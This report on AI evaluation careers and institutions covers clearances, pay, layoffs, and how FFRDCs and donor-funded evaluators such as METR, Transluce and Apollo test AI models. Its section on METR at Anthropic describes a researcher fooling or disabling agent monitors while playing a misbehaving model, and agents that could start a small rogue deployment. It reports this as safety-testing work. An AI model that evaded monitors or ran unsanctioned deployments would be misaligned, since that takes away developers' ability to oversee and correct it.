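Most agencies sort classified information by how much harm its disclosure could do. Disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. A clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to its level, but that person must also need the information for a particular job. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who tests drones can't read classified information about submarines unless the work requires it.

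The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information separately. An L clearance is roughly equivalent to Secret and allows access to only the least sensitive information about nuclear weapon design. A Q clearance requires the same kind of investigation as Top Secret and can cover all levels of that information. A physicist at Los Alamos who grades a model's answers about bomb design would normally need a Q.

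### How someone gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. The process has five steps:

1. An employer with classified work decides that a particular job requires a clearance and sponsors the candidate. Employers aren't supposed to sponsor people just in case a clearance becomes useful.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record.
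3. Investigators check these answers against official records and, particularly for Top Secret, interview people who know the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work.
4. An adjudicator, the official who makes the decision, weighs what the investigators found against national guidelines. A debt or a foreign relative doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but lying about one can.
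5. Automated checks look for new problems, such as an arrest, for as long as the person holds a job that requires the clearance.

The government is changing several of these steps. It is gradually introducing a simpler questionnaire, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the clearance system for the president. At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering the investigations that cleared staff underwent every few years, with a few exceptions, because the automated checks had replaced them. The agency is also trying to speed up its work with AI. An official says the software makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes them to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,'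 clearance agency says*).

Candidates can save time by checking their forms carefully. In that quarter, the government rejected 2.9 percent of cases at the start of the process, often because of missing fingerprints or an incomplete application. Rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

### How long it takes

The most useful figures for applicants to these organizations are the averages for defense contractor employees, which ClearanceJobs reported from a meeting of a government and industry advisory committee.

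| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case and completing the forms | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation, so a candidate may be less than halfway through the process when the investigators finish.

The Performance Accountability Council reports much shorter times for the whole government. From January to March 2026, cases averaged 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret clearances, and 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances. The council's targets are 40 and 75 days. The averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they also include many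 military recruits, which makes them a poor guide for contractors.

Leaving out the slowest tenth has a large effect. From April to June, high-risk investigations took an average of 67 days among the fastest 90 percent of cases and 82 days among all cases. If x is the average for the slowest tenth, then:

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × x = 82

By this calculation, the slow group waits an average of 217 days, more than three times the average for everyone else. For moderate-risk investigations, the slow group's average is 129 days. People who have lived abroad or have complicated finances are more likely to be in the slow group and should plan for a longer-than-average wait.

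Contractors' older figures also counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) put the time for a Secret clearance at 156 days in March. At least part of the increase to the later figure of 197 days comes from the new way of counting, so it doesn't prove that the process became slower.

None of these numbers is very reliable. According to GAO, a 2023 inspector general's review of seven intelligence organizations found that several didn't record their processing times accurately. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from a job board, says GAO found in December 2025 that 86 percent of the agency data it reviewed on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of that data was off by more than 20 percent. In *DCSA Processing Times*, another guide from the same job board, Jones notes that the council changed its Secret figure for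 late 2025 from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

The wait could also get longer. DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report for the same quarter gives 121,000, perhaps because it counts fewer kinds of cases. Part of the increase came from automated checks on people who already hold clearances. The number of alerts that needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in three months.

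### From job offer to first classified task

A new hire who has never held a clearance needs an interim Secret clearance before starting the assurance job at the Applied Physics Laboratory. An interim clearance is a provisional decision, based on the first checks, that lets someone begin work while the investigation continues.

The timeline below uses the contractor averages for Top Secret clearances. It assumes the laboratory takes ten days to open her case and each security briefing takes five days to arrange. It also assumes the interim decision comes 24 days after she submits her forms, since that was the government-wide average for preliminary decisions on high-risk positions.

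| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | She accepts the offer |
| 10 | The laboratory opens her case |
| 30 | She has submitted her forms, and the investigation begins |
| 54 | She gets an interim Secret clearance and can start work |
| 59 | After a briefing, she begins her first Secret task |
| 127 | The investigators finish |
| 253 | She gets her Top Secret clearance |
| 258 | After another briefing, she begins her first Top Secret task |

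The candidate can start work in about two months, but her first Top Secret task comes eight and a half months after the offer. If DCSA refuses her the interim clearance, she can't start on day 54. She could still get the final clearance, but the laboratory might not hold the job open for another six months, so it's safer for her to keep her current job until she has the interim clearance.

MITRE's AI security engineer can start without a clearance but must get Top Secret/SCI and pass a polygraph within a year. If the Top Secret case opens on the first day and takes the average 243 days, 122 days remain for the SCI approval and the polygraph. An engineer whose case is among the slowest 10% could easily miss the deadline.

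New staff can do a good deal of work while they wait for a clearance. An engineer could write test software, try it on public models and prepare unclassified test questions, which a cleared colleague could later run on the real system. MITRE's department for generative AI and AI agents works across the full range of federal agencies, so a new hire there may be able to spend the first months on a civilian system. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted across the government can begin work before the final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate.

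The delay encourages managers to hire people who already have clearances. When a cleared person moves between organizations within the Defense Department, DCSA approves the transfer in about two days on average, while a newcomer's clearance takes months. An unresolved alert from an automated check can stall the transfer. Contractors' representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable estimate of how long resolving an alert takes, according to ClearanceJobs.

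A manager who needs someone on a Top Secret project within three months has little choice but to hire a person who already holds a clearance. Relatively few cleared people have tested the newest AI models, because most of that experience is in companies where nobody needs a clearance. A manager with a longer contract could start an uncleared specialist on unclassified work early and have a stronger team by the second year.

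### Who can apply

Only US citizens can get a regular clearance, so naturalized citizens are eligible but permanent residents are not. A second nationality doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, though adjudicators will ask about it.

The main exception is a limited access authorization, which an agency can give to a foreign national with a rare skill it needs for a specific project. It allows access only up to Secret and doesn't cover nuclear weapon design or most intelligence information, so it would be of little use for the Top Secret jobs above or for grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons. Foreign nationals can still work on unclassified projects if the employer, the sponsor and export-control law allow it. It is worth asking about this before applying, because even the laboratory's assurance job, which includes health care work, requires citizenship.

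The citizenship rule serves a security purpose, but it shrinks the pool of AI experts who can do classified work. People on temporary visas earn a large share of US doctorates in computer science, and many of them later build frontier models at US companies. The engineers who know a model best may therefore be unable to help the government test it on classified questions.

### Pay

The posted salaries are high by most standards. The salary midpoint is $152,000 for MITRE's AI security engineer and $217,500 for its cyber intelligence AI engineer. Lincoln Laboratory offers recent graduates $116,400 to $140,000 and experienced engineers up to $182,200. The Applied Physics Laboratory's range of $100,000 to $245,000 is too wide to be much help, so applicants may want to ask which part applies to someone with their experience.

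Most US nonprofits must file a yearly tax return, called Form 990, that names their highest-paid staff and shows what they earned. According to ProPublica's *The Mitre Corporation*, MITRE paid $1.31 billion in wages in 2024, excluding executive pay. MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows that 10,374 people worked there at some point in the year, so the average was about $126,000. This understates pay for a full year's work because some of those people joined or left partway through. Dividing by the 9,400 staff MITRE had in early 2025 gives about $140,000, which is probably closer.

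MITRE also spent about $573 million on pensions, other benefits and payroll taxes, or $55,000 for each person who worked there, so the retirement plan is worth checking when comparing offers. The most senior people earned far more than the average. The chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, received $1.04 million. Wen Masters, who has since become head of MITRE's center for AI, cyber and design, received $565,762. One technical specialist, a MITRE Fellow, received $516,609, so it is possible to earn that much without running a division, but the filing lists individual pay only for people at the top of the scale.

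The EleutherAI Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI models work and how to align them, pays much less. Lucidodata's *The EleutherAI Institute*, which summarizes the nonprofit's 2024 return, lists pay of $165,000 for the lead researcher, $125,000 for the lead engineer and $104,000 for another researcher. The last figure is below the minimum for any MITRE job in the table.

EleutherAI is one small group, so its salaries may not be typical of the whole philanthropic field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also files tax returns, which applicants can look up on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The comparison with MITRE is rough because the tax figures are for 2024, while most of the postings are more recent, and a posted range doesn't show where in the range most people start.

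Pay at AI companies is even harder to compare because they don't file these returns. Their staff often receive shares as well as a salary, so posted salaries usually understate what they earn. An anonymous MITRE employee wrote on Glassdoor that the company's salaries lagged behind the rest of the technology industry. That is one person's view, but it fits the general pattern. Contractors under federal cost controls would struggle to match an offer that includes shares in a fast-growing AI company.

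### Billing, publishing and outside work

Engineers at these organizations usually charge their hours to particular projects, and the sponsors pay for those hours. This gives them varied work. A software engineer whom MITRE laid off in 2025 still gave the company five stars in the Glassdoor review *Got RIFed* (2025), praising clever colleagues and interesting work on several contracts. But the engineer warned that projects could be hard to find in the wrong department, and advised newcomers to network.

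Other reviewers were much less happy. In Glassdoor's *Mass layoffs, job insecurity, unfair titles and merit structures* (2026), a MITRE data scientist alleged that managers had used spreadsheets of billed hours to decide whom to lay off, without considering skill or tenure. The reviewer who complained about salaries also said that MITRE was cutting experienced remote workers because they couldn't do classified work. Anonymous reviews are weak evidence, and unhappy employees are probably more likely to write them. However, the complaints are plausible, because MITRE has to find another way to pay anyone whose project ends.

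Billing can also affect the quality of an assessment. A tester who thinks a system needs another month of testing can do it only if the task order funds it. Testers who need another project from the same sponsor share their employer's incentive not to embarrass that sponsor. Managers can reduce this pressure by promising people some paid time between projects, though the money comes out of overhead or discretionary funds.

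Anyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life, and people with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) must also submit related writing for review before publishing it. Someone who spends five years testing models on classified questions may have little to show a future employer. People who want a research career should look for projects with public results, such as MITRE's OCCULT, or agree in advance on what they can publish.

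Outside work is restricted too, because a tester who advised an AI vendor on weekends could create a conflict of interest for an FFRDC. Unpaid work on open-source software is less of a problem, but staff should still ask first.

Most of the skills, such as choosing test cases, calculating sample sizes and red-teaming AI agents, transfer well to AI companies and nonprofit evaluators. A clearance and knowledge of how a particular agency buys and approves software are much less useful outside government work. Moving from an AI company into government work is slower for engineers who have never held a clearance, because they must go through the whole clearance process.

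### Layoffs and new hiring

FFRDCs have long offered stable careers. One Glassdoor reviewer in 2023 had been at MITRE for more than 20 years. But in April 2025, MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 people by early June. That was a little under 5 percent of its staff, which FFXnow put at 9,400, citing a local business newspaper.

MITRE's spokesperson blamed the layoffs on lost or canceled contracts. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025) reports that the administration had announced the cancellation of more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts. At the company's average cost of about $185,000 a year in pay and benefits, $28 million would support at most 150 people for a year, so the announced cancellations explain only part of the 442 layoffs.

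Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, explained the layoffs more fully in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). Some involved consulting work that MITRE had drifted into over the years, and others involved projects that it no longer expected to get. He wanted MITRE to return to running its research centers and doing "hard engineering" instead of becoming "a kind of job shop". Federal spending cuts had sped up a change he was already making. By July 2026 he was arguing that the whole US research system should reorganize around specific national problems (Edwards, 2026, *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*).

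MITRE has continued to shrink, and its work has shifted toward defense. Its federal contract revenue fell 11 percent, from $2.02 billion in Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* to $1.79 billion in the *2026 Top 100*. Civilian revenue fell 41 percent, from $807 million to $475 million, while defense revenue rose 9 percent. This hurts people who can't get a clearance, and it leaves fewer civilian projects for newcomers to work on while they wait for one.

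Hiring also shows signs of recovery. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does MITRE have?* (2026) estimated that MITRE had 8,584 employees in June 2026, 15 percent fewer than in 2023, but 545 active job postings, more than twice as many as in 2025. MITRE may be replacing some laid-off staff with people who have different skills or clearances, though one opening can produce several postings.

Commercial contractors also made cuts. In the spring of 2025, 13 federal contractors, including MITRE, gave notice of 2,425 job losses in Virginia and Maryland. Many of these jobs were in foreign aid, and Leidos accounted for only 49 of the losses. Booz Allen had about 33,000 employees that fall, and its customer-facing staff had shrunk by 10 percent in a year as its work for civilian agencies weakened, according to Bloomberg Government's *Booz Allen Job Cuts Expand as Government Contract Work Slows* (2025).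 Large companies can sometimes move people to other customers instead of laying them off. Deloitte, for example, lost more than 100 federal contracts but could transfer some staff to its commercial business.

None of these companies reported how many AI testers lost their jobs. The clearest loss of testing work was at the Institute for Defense Analyses after the cuts to DOT&E. An applicant can learn more about how secure a job is by asking which contract pays for it, when that contract ends and what happened to the last team whose funding ran out.

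For the nuclear weapons laboratories, the documented staff losses are among the federal employees who oversee their work. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost more staff than it had recently gained. Even if a laboratory kept all its AI testers, the government could have fewer officials able to judge the quality of their work.

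## How the work compares with that of philanthropically funded organizations

Nonprofits funded mainly by foundations and donors also test AI models and advise governments. METR evaluates frontier models, especially whether they might act against their developers' wishes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes advice on frontier AI for the US government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. None of the three has a sponsoring agency.

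### Five questions

| Organization | Who chooses the topic | Who pays | What staff may see | Who can stop publication | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Usually the sponsor | Federal agencies | Agency systems and data, some of it classified | The agency that ordered the work | No one, but the agency usually has a decision to make |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | Military sponsors, or the laboratory when it uses its own research money | Mostly the Defense Department and NASA | Weapons, sensors and test aircraft | The sponsor | No one, but a military program is usually waiting |
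| Los Alamos | Mostly the Energy Department | Mostly the Energy Department | Nuclear weapons information, and models that developers provide | The Energy Department | No one; the developer decides what to fix |
| RAND | Sponsors at its FFRDCs; RAND and its donors elsewhere | Agencies and donors | Classified data for some FFRDC work | The sponsor, for FFRDC work | No one |
| METR | METR, within limits agreed with the developer | Donors | Unreleased models and some internal company records | No one outright, but a developer can remove non-public information | No one; the developer decides |
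| IAPS and GovAI | Their staff, within what donors will fund | Mostly foundations and donors | Mostly public information | Usually only the organization itself | No one |

None of these organizations can force anyone to act. But an agency that pays MITRE to test a chatbot usually has a purchasing decision to make, so it gets the findings when it needs them. METR's findings go to a developer that may have strong commercial reasons not to change its plans. IAPS and GovAI often have to persuade officials who never asked for their advice.

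Donors also influence the choice of topic, but more loosely than sponsors do. A foundation might pay for a year of research on frontier AI, while a task order might specify 500 questions about veterans' benefits. The looser arrangement makes quick criticism easier. IAPS responded to Executive Order 14409 on the day the president signed it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected the views of the institute's experts, who mostly welcomed the order. But one objected that the government had left independent evaluators no apparent role in its benchmarking, and wanted officials to consider biological and other risks as well as cyber ones. MITRE's staff might well agree, but saying so would mean criticizing agencies that pay MITRE.

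Agencies sometimes ask both kinds of organization for advice. In 2025, MITRE and METR each answered a White House request for ideas on the AI Action Plan. The two groups can want quite different things from the same policy. For the government's plan for AI research, MITRE (2025) proposed, among other things, using AI to speed up drug discovery and respond to pandemics. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* instead called for the plan to include research on making AI itself secure and trustworthy.

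Philanthropically funded groups are small compared with the federal research centers, but no longer small compared with CAISI, the government's own tester of frontier models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. MITRE's FFRDCs spend more than 30 times METR's total in federal research money in a single year, though most of it goes to work other than AI assurance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), FFRDCs performed 17 percent of federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, up from 5 percent in 1953.

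### RAND's two sources of money

Besides federal money, RAND receives philanthropic grants for AI work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it $10.5 million and then another $5 million for work on emerging technology. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, backed Canary, a joint project by METR and RAND to test models for dangerous capabilities. Canary received about $38 million, about $17 million of it for METR, leaving about $21 million for RAND.

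These grants total about $36.5 million, roughly 15 percent of the federal research money RAND's FFRDCs spent in fiscal 2025 alone. The comparison understates philanthropy's role in RAND's AI work, because the FFRDCs' spending covers all kinds of defense and security research and RAND may have received other grants since.

Federal rules require an FFRDC inside a larger organization to be a separate operating unit. RAND puts its donor-funded AI research in a different division from its FFRDCs, and its reports normally state which unit did the work and who paid for it. RAND also says that clients and donors have no influence over its findings. The separation between units keeps federal money and secret data apart from the donors' projects. The staff are less separate, because the units share a president and researchers can work for more than one unit.

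The arrangement drew criticism in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests, a policy that many people in Open Philanthropy's circle favored. RAND defended its advice as part of its normal work informing policymakers. Politico didn't show that a donor had changed any of that advice. Still, the funding statement in each RAND report matters, because an official who knows RAND as a defense research center may assume that the Pentagon paid for a paper when a foundation did.

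### What each side publishes

A small sample of public work gives some idea of how different the agendas are. For METR, the sample includes every 2026 item on its updates page up to November 5, except three about its own funding, security and handling of secrets. For MITRE and IAPS, it includes the 2025 and 2026 publications mentioned in this section and earlier ones. Because the Applied Physics Laboratory publishes so little about AI testing, its two items include an undated one.

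"Fielded systems" here includes systems that an agency is still developing or considering. Each item counts once, under its main subject, except the Defense Department assurance framework, which appears under both MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory because researchers from both helped write it.

| Organization | Fielded systems | Cyber | Weapons risk | Misalignment | Regulation and policy | Other |
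|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE (8 items) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR (11) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| IAPS (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MITRE's cyber items are the OCCULT tests, two expansions of the ATLAS catalog and the study of the OpenClaw agent. METR's seven items on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people didn't intend) include reviews of company safety reports, attempts to defeat the software that monitors AI agents, and testimony to the Senate. METR's other four items cover the general abilities of new models and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Counting the Senate testimony as policy would also be reasonable, but would hardly change the pattern.

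The empty column for weapons risk is misleading because the national laboratories' nuclear tests are classified. The Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE also do defense work that never becomes public. A full count would therefore show far more work on weapons and probably more on cyberattacks. METR keeps some findings confidential too. The sample is too small to support percentages, and MITRE has published much more than these eight items.

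The two groups' public agendas barely overlap. MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory mostly study whether a system works for its users and how an enemy might attack it, while METR mostly studies whether the model itself might cause harm. An agency with a benefits assistant would learn almost nothing from METR's reports about whether the assistant misreads medical letters, and little from MITRE's public work about whether the underlying model tends to hide its mistakes.

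### METR inside Anthropic

METR has gained unusually deep access to AI companies without a government contract. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR saw the complete report, including the parts Anthropic removed from the public version, and judged whether Anthropic's reasons for removing them were sound (METR 2026).

A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning the company can read.

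That spring METR also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR found that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

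In a May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The arrangement became closer in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

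Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove material from them. It did so in November, when METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

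METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These rights are valuable because they let readers know that the published evidence is incomplete. But readers can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. As METR's access grew over the year, its conclusions became harder for outsiders to verify. A national laboratory that tests AI models for nuclear knowledge has the same problem, except that its disclosures are restricted by law rather than by Anthropic.

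METR has published unwelcome findings about companies that gave it access. It found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitors. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had also found new vulnerabilities.

It is harder to show that such reports change what a company does, because the company decides how to respond.

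### Other evaluators on a developer's terms

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and has a commercial arrangement with Accenture, whose federal subsidiary is one of the contractors that agencies use. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

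By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one customer, but the team doing the work could. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also said that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

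OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that his company would also give outsiders employee-level access. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are nonprofits or have worked mainly as outside safety evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

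Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests for deception and other misbehavior. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will see at least one. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

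Transluce has some protections. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. It keeps editorial control, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete findings. The restriction on internal models is still serious, because companies may use their strongest models themselves long before anyone else can, and an evaluator could report even the worst problem in such a model to the committee but not to the public.

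Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models try to do this in tests or in use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

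METR is assigned to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared its role to contract work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than employee-level access.

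A benefits agency that hires MITRE can require access to the vendor's software in the purchase contract and refuse to buy if the vendor won't cooperate. METR and Transluce have no such leverage. They can decline to take part or complain publicly, but then they may lose the access that makes their work useful. METR's donors protect it from financial pressure by AI companies, but they can't give it a right to access those companies' systems.

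### Should FFRDCs test frontier models?

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu that proposes FFRDCs as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the order's classified benchmark and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. An FFRDC could do the testing without depending on developers for money.

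She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centers. The center's staff would test the model on a secure, isolated system and keep complete logs. For each standard, they would then report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it didn't, or that they couldn't tell. The director of the NSA would still make the final decision.

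Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors run the tests and officials decide whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports separating the two jobs, but it is less helpful on funding, because cloud companies normally hire and pay their FedRAMP assessors, which Liu wants to avoid for AI.

FFRDCs don't need the developers' income, but they can still have a stake in the result. The NSA is the main sponsor of the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, and it wants early access to powerful models. A finding that a model exceeds the threshold makes that model eligible for up to 30 days of government access. The center's staff might judge the model fairly anyway, but they would know which answer their sponsor preferred. The Defense Department could reduce the problem by giving the work to a center with a different main sponsor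 and having a second center repeat some of the tests.

Speed is another difficulty. If officials start the paperwork for a task order only when a developer volunteers a model, they could use up much of the 30-day window. A standing task order, with cleared staff and equipment already in place, would largely solve this.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which includes the memo, 20 to 30 staff-years could support 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or roughly one staff-year per evaluation. Finishing an evaluation within the 30-day window would therefore take about 12 people working at once. A team of 20 to 30 could handle about two models at a time, so if three developers volunteered models in the same month, one would have to wait or get a lighter test.

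Secure equipment and report writing bring the total to between 38 and 58 staff-years. Liu gives the current ceiling for defense FFRDCs as 6,053, so the program would use less than 1 percent of it. That is feasible, although the centers already postpone other projects because of the limit. The memo suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterward.

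The later amount is two to five times CAISSI's whole budget. Liu argues that CAISSI lacks the money to test so many models in 30 days and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The second reason is stronger, because if Congress or the Defense Department can find new money for FFRDCs, it could in principle find it for CAISSI.

Liu's proposal would do little about secrecy. The center's report would be classified and would go to both the sponsor and the director of the NSA. Tech Policy Press has pointed out that companies would presumably learn how their own models scored while the public, and possibly developers without clearances, would not, and the proposal wouldn't change this. Its main benefit would be a separate record inside the government. If the director overruled the assessors, cleared members of Congress or an inspector general could at least find out and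 ask why.

### The clearinghouse alternative

Less than two weeks before Liu's memo, the same organization, the Federation of American Scientists, had published a rival approach, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, where the public doesn't rely on manufacturers' own safety claims. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies that join and assign an auditor to each job.

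The assignment rule is the best part of the proposal. When a developer picks its own auditor, an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose the next job. If a clearinghouse instead assigns jobs at random among ten auditors, an auditor that has just written a harsh report still has a one-in-ten chance of getting the developer's next job. Developers still pay for the audits, but they can no longer use the money to reward a particular firm.

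The clearinghouse would also suit groups such as METR and Apollo. They already have experience inside AI companies, and accreditation could give them steadier funding and agreed terms of access. Not all auditors would need security clearances, so they could publish more than an FFRDC that works with a classified benchmark.

Its main weakness is that companies could choose not to join. Developers with more to hide would have less reason to join, unless large customers or insurers demanded an audit. Accreditation also requires standards, which are still at an early stage. Garcia and Siegel Singh note that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and they ask Congress to preserve a meaningful role for government. A federal clearinghouse could also face political pressure. Controlling the conclusions of ten private auditors would be harder than controlling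 those of one government office, but whoever ran the clearinghouse could still decide which auditors to accredit.

The two proposals would work better together than either would alone, because FFRDCs could test classified cyber and weapons capabilities while accredited auditors examined the rest. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) finished an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI dangers. Liu wrote her memo as one of the federation's AI safety fellows. These connections are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

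### Donors, shared views and friends at AI companies

One risk of philanthropic funding is its dependence on a few large donors. Coefficient Giving has supported much of the field, including GovAI and IAPS, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in a subject, several organizations might have to drop it at about the same time. MITRE also depends heavily on a few funders, but Congress debates federal budgets in public, whereas a foundation can change its priorities privately.

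Some of the donors and their advisers have close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has since moved a large part of that stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and once led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and later joined the company. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate nonprofit in 2023.

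METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have to stay away from its audit, and that METR would probably fail the same test. Gyges also considers METR too small to check Anthropic and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

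METR's size is the easiest of these problems to fix, and the $71 million should help. The social ties are harder to avoid because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them know one another. METR has published weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitors, which is some evidence that its staff can criticize the company despite these ties. This doesn't prove that METR would publish every damaging finding, since outsiders can't see what a friendlier or less friendly reviewer would have written. Conflict disclosures and waiting periods before evaluators take jobs at a developer would help, and OpenAI's program includes rules on both.

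Gyges's argument is strongest on authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank can't remove one for being unhelpful, while METR's position depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Long relationships with the people under review are a problem at FFRDCs as well as at philanthropically funded organizations. Many FFRDC staff have worked for years beside the officials whose programs they assess, and would fail a strict accountant's test of independence.

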